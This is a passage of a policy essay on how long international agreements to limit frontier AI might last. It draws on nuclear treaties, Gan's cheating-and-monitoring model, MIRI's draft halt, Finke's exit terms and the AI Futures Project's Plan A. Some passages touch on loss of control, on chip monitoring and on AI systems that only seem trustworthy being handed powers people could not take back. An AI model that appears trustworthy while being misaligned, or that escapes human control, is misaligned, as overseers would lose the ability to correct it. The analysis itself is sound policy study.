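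AI systems that do research would be a bigger problem, because a regime built around human researchers would miss them. Tadepalli asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and the compute needed for each task to fall fast enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure isn't a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a treaty would restrict. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a freeze on compute would stop AI progress.

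### Gan's agreement clock

An agreement can also weaken while AI capabilities are frozen. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their frontier AI systems but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The gap between the countries stays the same, but the time it would take to close it in secret gets shorter.

#### The follower's secret advance

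One country leads the other by six months. The follower progresses by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which initially account for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer ideas left to pick up as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, but the speed of research at a given level of capability doubles only once a year because research has diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more compute when it starts, so it needs less time to catch up. After complying for 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months.

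The response window is the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme before the cheater catches up. If restarting takes a month or two, the leader has to discover the cheating that long before the window closes.

#### The price of deterrence

Gan assigns a value to each way the pause could turn out for a country:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
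| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

These values make cheating tempting. A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes detection until the window closes. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts, and both get 1.0, as they would in a race.

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of discoveries a month while cheating is under way, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance of escaping detection throughout the window is e^(−*mw*), so complying is at least as good as cheating if:

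**2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*)**

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. A 32 per cent chance of catching the cheater in time is enough, because the cheater would lose so much if caught. If the window halves, monitoring must be twice as intense.

Monitoring at intensity *m* also reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. A country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so it will not accept a reduction of more than 1.5. This limits *m* to 0.056, and at that intensity the window has to last at least 6.89 months.

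| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but the two countries would rather race than pay for it. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

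#### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

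In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. The 31.8 months for cheaper monitoring is only the point where the model stops applying, because so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

The equal-compute result matters most for the United States and China, whose positions could become closer over time. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to close the six-month gap. In that case, cooperation could start only if monitoring were cheaper.

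#### What the model assumes

Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries, "not an estimated treaty lifetime", and they depend heavily on assumptions. He chose the values of the four outcomes, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. He took the targets of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and derived the role of the leader's ideas from them. He also assumed that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

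In the model, a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. This assumption is questionable because in one of Gan's simulations, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, even though the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole pause. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it for something decisive, such as an attack.

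The model leaves out the possibility that a treaty would limit chip production. If compute stopped growing as a result, the response window would stop shrinking. The model also leaves out progress made outside the two programmes. If academics or companies elsewhere kept publishing better methods, a cheater could use them, and the window would shrink faster.

Nuclear treaties left each side with some capacity to cheat, such as the warheads the United States keeps in storage, but that capacity didn't double every six months. Overtaking a rival also mattered less, because the slower country could still retaliate. An AI agreement would need monitoring that improved every year to keep the same deterrent effect.

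### Losses that governments cannot reverse

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He describes a regime that prohibits training above a compute threshold and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. He then lists 15 developments that could make such a regime much harder or impossible to achieve, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

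| Problem | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of hardware | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chip-making spreads to more places | |
| Thresholds stop working | | Training spreads across small sites; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI need less compute |
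| Dangerous models exist | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one can operate and spread without people |
| Politics turns against restraint | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; enforcement is weak | Society comes to depend on AI; the world divides among more powers | |

Barnett's most important distinction is between training a model and running it. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a single small cluster can run the finished model. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. The owner of a dangerous model could delete every copy and still have no way to prove to a rival that it had done so.

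Nuclear arms control had no equivalent problem with destroying weapons. Soviet and American inspectors watched each other eliminate missiles under the INF Treaty, and a government that wanted them back had to build them again. Both sides still knew how to build missiles, but that knowledge is much less useful than having one. A trained model is closer to the missile than to the knowledge, because a government that kept a copy could use it without training it again.

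This difference also makes a lapse more serious. The United States and the Soviet Union had no ratified limits on long-range offensive weapons for 17 years, but START I could still reduce those weapons afterwards. If an AI agreement lapsed for one year and somebody trained a dangerous model, a new agreement could not restore the situation before the lapse. It would have to control who ran the model, on far more computers than the first agreement had covered.

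Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. They could track chips, limit the spread of chip-making equipment and develop monitoring methods now, without having to decide whether to halt AI.

His ratings are judgements, and he works for an organisation that wants a halt. He acknowledges that less demanding policies, such as legal liability for AI companies, would not need the same monitoring. The argument is strongest for a regime that must prevent even a single dangerous model, and it doesn't prove that every AI agreement would be short-lived.

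### Few chipmakers

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, as MIRI describes in a post defending its proposed agreement. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the necessary memory. A regime that included a handful of governments could therefore count new chips as they left the factory. Old chips wear out and become obsolete, so countries without access to new ones would fall behind.

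Nuclear history only partly supports this argument, because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite export controls. Pakistan's programme used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from a European enrichment project in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controlling the suppliers helped until their knowledge spread to others.

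Advanced chips should be harder to copy than centrifuges. Pakistan needed machines that worked well enough to make material for a few bombs, and had years to do it. A country making its own AI chips would have to compete with factories that keep improving. MIRI reports that China is trying to reproduce every part of the supply chain and is making slow progress.

The suppliers would also have to stay united. The United States made an exception to nuclear export rules for India because it wanted a closer partnership, and governments that make a lot of money from chips would have reasons to allow exceptions too.

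Control over chips also does little to keep the leading countries in a treaty. The United States and China already have many of the chips, and either could use them after leaving. If China could make advanced chips without foreign help, it would lose less by leaving. The ABM and INF treaties ended because a leading power left, and controlling suppliers would not have prevented that.

### A coalition without every country

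MIRI argues that an agreement could work before every country joined. Members would receive access to supervised compute and help with costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and be barred from selling AI services to members. Members would also prohibit their citizens from helping with forbidden research anywhere. Against a project that came close to superintelligence, they could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling hardware.

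The NPT is good evidence that an arms control regime can stay in force even though some states never joined and one withdrew. American protection helped keep South Korea and Japan in the treaty, which suggests that an AI coalition would last longer if its leaders could offer members something comparable. They might offer access to powerful AI systems, as long as those systems were safe enough to share.

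The NPT's long life is much weaker evidence that an AI regime would achieve its purpose than that it would last. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can respond to a violator, but neither case was a clear success, and such failures would be more dangerous under an AI regime than under the NPT. MIRI itself says that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's restraint.

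MIRI expects that a country with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better algorithms alone. That may be right if outsiders had to make the discoveries themselves, but it would be wrong if, as the catch-up estimates suggest, they could copy the coalition's models or methods. A partial coalition would therefore need to guard its research closely, and companies would have to stop publishing much of what they now publish.

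### Better monitoring

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements, even soon, if they had enough political will. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. More sophisticated methods would reveal less about what the chips were doing:

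- **Location checks.** A chip could prove roughly where it was by how quickly it answered signals from servers around the world.
- **Bandwidth limits.** Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not exchange enough data to train a large model together.
- **Secure processors.** A tamper-proof device attached to each chip could record samples of its memory and compare them with the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart think that one version could be ready in less than two years.

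Most of the methods in the review need years of development. The review also considers algorithmic progress and distributed training to be core difficulties, since both let smaller groups of chips do forbidden work. Monitoring would have to improve faster than cheating became easier.

Nuclear monitoring improved, but usually after a failure such as the one in Iraq. Governments managing AI risk might not have time to learn from a failure. The improvements also depended on continued political consent. Russia refused to let New START inspections resume even though inspectors knew how to carry them out.

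Methods that reveal only whether a country is complying would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The INF Treaty's factory sensor is a Cold War precedent. Barnett cites the START negotiations as evidence that deeply hostile governments can agree to intrusive inspections, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers START I perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START I's inspections lasted 15 years, so rivals can accept such access for a long time, though Russia and the United States no longer grant it to each other.

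### A shared fear of catastrophe

Rivals might keep an AI agreement because both feared what would happen without it. The usual reason for racing is the belief that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if this is true, a race would be disastrous even for the leader. Its rivals might attack before it finished, or it might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if it kept control, whoever commanded the system could overthrow the country's own political order.

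They conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Verification is easier in a trust dilemma because it only has to reassure governments that already want to comply.

Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, but greater fear of catastrophe could change that. He gives a country's secret advance a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If both governments believed the chance was above 34 per cent, and his other inputs stayed the same, cheating would be worth less than complying, so monitoring would not be needed to deter either country.

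But fear can also weaken deterrence. When Gan set the risk of catastrophe from a race at 80 per cent, the figure in his scenario, the leader preferred to keep waiting even after it caught the follower cheating. Its threat to restart was therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower at the start of the pause. Europeans similarly doubted American nuclear protection in the 1970s. Fear makes an agreement last only if each government fears its own AI as well as its rival's.

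Fear of nuclear war has helped governments reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But that fear did not preserve the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty or New START, or lead to new limits at the Shenzhen summit in November. Each government believed it could avoid nuclear war by deterring the others, with or without a treaty.

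Losing control of AI would be different, because a country could not prevent it by deterring a rival. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but this risk did not stop the secret Soviet programme, partly because Soviet officials suspected that the United States had one too. Governments also disagree far more about the danger of AI than they did about the effects of a nuclear explosion. A government that thinks its own researchers can keep control of AI has little reason to share others' fear of losing it.

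## Can a regime that will probably end still be part of a sound AI plan?

A regime that will probably end can still be useful if people need it for only a decade or two, and if an early lapse would leave them safer than having had no regime. Limits on AI that must hold forever don't meet the first condition. Some temporary pauses may not meet the second, because chips and research can accumulate during a pause and make the race afterwards much faster.

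### The argument against relying on limits alone

The argument has four premises:

- **Regimes end.** Any agreement to limit AI would have some chance of ending each year.
- **The danger remains.** Once people know how to build dangerous AI, someone can build it for as long as the technology exists.
- **A lapse removes the barrier.** When the limits stop binding, any government or company with enough chips can do what they prohibited.
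- **One failure is enough.** A single dangerous system could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

If all four hold, limits alone can postpone a catastrophe but can't rule it out.

There is good evidence that regimes end, at least for agreements between military rivals, but it doesn't make an end certain. If a regime's hazard rate started at 2.3 per cent a year and halved every 20 years, it would have a 52 per cent chance of never ending. However, no agreement between rivals has shown such a steady fall, and a 52 per cent chance would still be a poor basis for everyone's safety.

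The danger is less certain to remain, because widely used safety methods or good defences could end it. MIRI doubts that defence would be enough, arguing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. Attackers may also have the better tools first, even where defenders would eventually win.

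When a treaty lapses, the legal barrier is gone, but governments don't always exceed the old limits, as the years of informal SALT II limits showed. Governments that feared their own AI might show similar restraint.

The claim that one failure is enough is the most disputed, because it depends on how powerful AI will become. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that many critics of a slowdown don't expect superintelligence soon. He does expect it, but agrees that a disruptive international slowdown would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

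The argument is strong if you accept all four premises, but it only counts against limits as the *final* plan, which few people propose. Anthony Aguirre comes close. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites him as arguing that nobody should ever develop AI above certain levels. An agreement to enforce that would have no planned end.

### The odds over ten years and over a hundred

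The half-lives estimated from past treaties imply very different odds for short and long plans:

| Half-life used | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 years (ABM, INF, New START and NPT) | 89% | 80% | 64% | 32% | 10% |
| 17.5 years (the same without the NPT) | 82% | 67% | 45% | 14% | 2% |
| 16 years (six treaties between military rivals) | 81% | 65% | 42% | 12% | 1% |

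The 95 per cent interval around the first of these half-lives is wide. Even at its short end, a regime has a 52 per cent chance of lasting ten years, so a ten-year plan has better than even odds across the whole interval. A plan for a century is risky even at the long end, where the regime's chance of lasting that long is only 63 per cent.

These odds apply only to treaties that have entered into force, and only to how long they remain legally binding. A cap on compute could stop working much sooner as algorithms improve. In Gan's model of a joint pause, monitoring stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.

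### Renewal, and what happens in the gaps

One reply to the argument is that no single treaty has to last forever, because governments can replace it. What matters then is how often a lapse leads to catastrophe before new limits take effect. Let *h* be the hazard rate, *p* the chance that a lapse ends in catastrophe, and *T* the number of years. If replacements are quick and no more durable than the original, then roughly:

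**Chance of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−*hpT*)**

At a hazard rate of 2.3 per cent a year, the results over a century are:

| Chance that a lapse is catastrophic | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 1% | 98% |

For a 90 per cent chance of getting through the century, no more than about one lapse in 21 can be catastrophic. If regimes lapse at the same rate as treaties between military rivals, the limit is one in 41. Renewal therefore makes permanent management much more plausible, provided that nearly every lapse is harmless.

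Whether a lapse is harmless depends largely on how long it lasts compared with how quickly someone could build a dangerous system. Neither the 14-month gap between START I and New START nor the longer gap from 1986 to 1994 led to disaster, but AI could change far more in that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an AI Futures Project estimate that developers working at full speed would need 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work. A 14-month gap would cover most of that period.

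Governments could make gaps between treaties less likely by writing a treaty whose limits, unlike New START's, continue until a successor takes effect. A party could still withdraw, but the limits would not expire just because negotiations were slow.

### Three designs for a temporary regime

A bridging regime has much better odds because it may need to last only years or decades. The difficulty is choosing a condition for ending it that is achievable and would end the danger. Three recent proposals approach this differently. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would halt the development of more capable AI until it is safe to resume. Finke's paper of July 2026 focuses on how an agreement should end. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026, would slow AI development without stopping it. The project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story about what governments should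 do, not a prediction of what they will do.

| | MIRI's draft | Finke's recommendation | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | A halt to large training runs and some research | A cap on training compute, to be raised in steps | A ceiling on capabilities, raised in steps, then a pause |
| Planned length | As long as necessary, possibly decades | 5 years, possibly 7 | About 10 years, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 |
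| Intended ending | Experts agree that alignment methods work, and other safeguards are in place | Members agree on conditions for raising the cap | People hand some powers to AI systems they have good reason to trust |
| Chance of lasting that long | 51% or 28%, for 30 years | 89% or 81%, for 5 years | 80% or 65%, for 10 years |

The first percentage in each pair uses the half-life of 31 years, and the second uses the 16 years for treaties between rivals.

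#### MIRI's halt

MIRI's draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two years to perform 10^24 operations.

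MIRI suggests several conditions for lifting the halt. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, should have years of success behind it, and experts should agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to continue development. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

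These conditions are demanding because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. MIRI thinks a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. It prefers an agreement that can last decades but that leaders can end sooner if the work goes well. It also doubts that AI can do the alignment research quickly, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy.

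The draft concedes that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. Leaders might fear that a secret project was close to superintelligence, and would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. This is the design's weakest point, because the harder alignment turns out to be, the longer the halt must last, and the less likely it is to last that long.

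#### Finke's exit terms

Finke reviewed the exit terms of past agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of the agreements set conditions for declaring the problem solved and ending the agreement. Their exit terms mostly covered how a government could leave while the problem remained.

He then rated possible conditions for relaxing AI limits against four standards:

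| Condition for relaxing limits | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparation have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

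Progress in safety is the condition that best reflects the risk, but it is hard to state precisely. In one test Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty body could have approved the system after the first test and learned of its mistake a week later.

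Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to relax them. His model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members first agreed to study the problem and settled on binding cuts later. Unlike the ozone cuts, the AI limits would apply from the start.

If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives a lot of power to any member that wants to end the limits, because it only has to refuse every proposal. The NPT's drafters avoided this problem by not letting the 1995 conference end the treaty.

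A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied, about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

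His reasoning applies better to a threat from outside the regime than to a member leaving it. If the United States or China withdrew, it would already have the data centres and could start training on the day its notice period ended.

#### Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

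Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing but is not a listed author, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until, in the mid-2030s, AI systems matched the best human experts. They would pause there and put those systems to work on alignment under heavy guard. If that succeeded, governments would give trusted AI systems control over nuclear weapons and similar powers around 2040, while people continued to make ordinary policy.

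Alexander argues that governments should get what they want from an AI deal "within a decade or two". One of his main reasons is the history of arms control, in which START I, New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran all had limited lives. He adds that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of the chips might need a little over a decade to reach a decisive advantage, and that improving technology would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

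One of the plan's authors estimates a 35 to 40 per cent risk that the deal would collapse or become badly impaired within five years, with collapse making up about half of that risk. The estimate is a judgement, but it implies a collapse risk of about 4 per cent a year, almost the same as the rate for past treaties between military rivals. If the full risk continued at the same pace, the deal would have about a 40 per cent chance of working properly for the ten years the plan needs.

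The AI Futures Project also considered a complete shutdown, similar to MIRI's proposal. According to Mowshowitz, the group was sympathetic but thought the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. If a deal ended after three years, Plan A would at least have produced three years of safety research with the help of better AI, while a shutdown would have gained time but produced less knowledge.

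That advantage is real only if governments can use such capable AI safely. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people and AI working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's best chance of success is to turn up evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

It is also debatable whether the handover in 2040 would end the risk. If the AI systems were trustworthy, they could enforce limits without the elections and quarrels that ended past treaties, so people would no longer depend on governments renewing an agreement. If the systems only seemed trustworthy, people might be unable to take the powers back. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.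 Plan A would then need permanent risk management, with AI systems much closer to being dangerous than today's.

#### How much a delay is worth

All three designs assume that extra time makes AI safer, but nobody has measured by how much. In Gan's example, which borrows the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk can fall to 8 per cent if a laboratory puts all its compute into safety research before resuming development, provided that research is productive enough. Otherwise, meeting the same safety standard could take years longer.

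*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, likewise argues that effort on safety matters more than the length of the delay. A bridging regime should therefore come with money, researchers and compute for safety work. Without them, ten years of limits would mostly just use up the time the regime was likely to last.

### A pause that lasts too long

Some critics worry about the opposite problem, that a temporary pause would become permanent. Both outcomes have precedents. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them under safety rules within a few years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what was supposed to be three months. The government then decided to abandon nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023.

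An AI pause might follow the German pattern because nobody knows how to prove that a powerful AI system is safe. If the rules required proof, developers might not be able to provide it for decades. Workers whose jobs AI threatened would have a reason to keep the pause, whatever its original purpose. Governments might also fear lifting it if a lot of unused compute had built up.

A needlessly long pause would deprive people of medicines and wealth that AI might have provided. Alexander adds that it would leave them exposed to other dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As work on alignment continued, the risk from AI would fall and the total risk from everything else would grow, until further delay did more harm than good. He guesses that that point would come after decades, not centuries.

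This worry is compatible with the evidence that treaties end. With a half-life of 31 years, about one regime in three would still be in force after 50 years. A regime might end while AI was still dangerous, or continue after AI had become safe.

#### Would enforcement become oppressive?

Enforcement would also become more intrusive as dangerous AI came to need less compute. MIRI itself says that monitoring ordinary computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. That is one reason it wants to restrict research, though doing so would mean telling scientists what they may study and publish.

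The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a similar objection to Plan A. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he accepts that Plan A is meant to avoid authoritarian government, but he thinks its controls violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He wants safety measures that keep power spread among companies, citizens and governments. Mowshowitz replies that Naam offers no plan for achieving this if superintelligence is coming.

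MIRI argues that the alternative would be worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. MIRI suggests narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency to prevent abuse of the controls.

That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but much less so if it is not. It also supports a short regime better than a long one. Monitoring a few hundred data centres for ten years is a modest extension of what governments already do with nuclear plants, but policing computer science research for fifty years would give officials powers they might keep after the reason for them had gone.

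An expiry date would be the obvious safeguard, but Finke notes that if AI developers were confident that members would not renew an agreement, they could spend its last years preparing to build as fast as possible once it expired.

### The rush after a pause

Nuclear testing offers a precedent for such a rush. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than fifty devices that autumn, including the largest bomb ever tested. A programme on that scale takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have done much of the work during the moratorium. The three countries agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty two years later, after the Soviet Union had obtained its test results.

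A rush to build AI could be far more dangerous if it came after a deal had broken down. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson examines this possibility for Plan A. The deal would hold back software from about 2030, but the world would keep building data centres. Total compute would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and about 10,000 times by 2040.

His concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do so even faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make this process about five times faster. The effect would multiply:

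| When the deal breaks down | Increase in compute since 2030 | Increase in speed | An explosion that would have taken a year now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 5² = 25-fold | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 5⁴ = 625-fold | Less than a day |

Banned algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish new algorithms, and regulators would ban any they judged too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could start using all the banned ones at once.

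The arithmetic depends on the fivefold rule holding across four factors of ten, which nobody has tested. Experiments, factories or electricity might limit the speed before then. But even if the true effect were much smaller, governments would have little time to negotiate a replacement.

#### Destroying the chips

Plan A's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China would put its own data centres in Canada on similar terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists destroying compute built after the deal as one of the plan's four principles.

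Davidson doubts that this would work. The victim might need several days to detect cheating and act, by which time the cheater could have finished or moved its best models elsewhere. He worries most that the victim would choose not to act, because a government that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear attack would here deter the punishment. To prevent quick rebuilding, both governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy.

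He suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically once they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone had checked it.

#### Does the speed matter?

*Plan A by AI 2040* responds that speed may not be a major cause of the risk, and that knowledge of how to align AI may matter more. If the years before the breakdown had produced reliable alignment methods, a fast explosion could turn out better than a slow one in 2030 would have. Davidson also accepts that extra speed does little harm if the explosion was almost certain to end in disaster anyway. In his view, the stored-up compute does most harm if AI would otherwise have developed gradually and fairly safely.

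The reply is sound for alignment, but speed also affects politics. People have to notice a problem, agree on what it is and decide to stop, and governments rarely do all of that in two weeks. Good methods also protect nobody if the country that wins the rush skips them to save time.

Davidson leans towards freezing hardware instead and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less unused compute if the deal ended. Governments could also add data centres later if that turned out to be safer, but they would be very reluctant to demolish ones they had already built. One drawback is that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Another is that people would probably find the AI's reasoning harder to read than if its capability gains had come from hardware. He isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

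MIRI considered a stricter agreement that would also dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke it might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The draft leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI and so that the agreement is easier to accept. This is a reasonable political choice, but it gives up much of the protection against a lapse.

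### Would an AI lapse be as survivable as the nuclear ones?

The world has survived lapses in nuclear arms control so far largely because rivals had time to respond and could always retaliate. If an AI regime lapsed, rivals might not have time to respond or be able to retaliate.

The harm from an AI regime lapsing would depend on when it lapsed and what it had allowed until then. If MIRI's halt ended after five years, and governments had also limited chip production, developers would resume from roughly where they had stopped. They would probably need many months to reach superintelligence, and safety researchers would have had five extra years. If Plan A ended in 2039, AI systems as capable as the best human experts would already be running on thousands of times more compute than in 2030. People might know far more about alignment, but they would have almost no time to correct a mistake.

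A late breakdown would also change who was likely to win. Before the deal, the United States would have about 80 per cent of the world's compute and China about 8 per cent, by the figures Davidson takes from the plan. By 2040 the US share would be 35 per cent and China's 20 per cent, and China would have access to the same published algorithms. American leaders might foresee this and leave the deal early, while they were still well ahead.

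Informal restraint would also be harder to maintain after AI limits expired. A rival might take a permanent lead within weeks, so each government would have a strong reason to restart development first. By comparison, a government that keeps to New START's limits today risks facing only a few hundred extra warheads.
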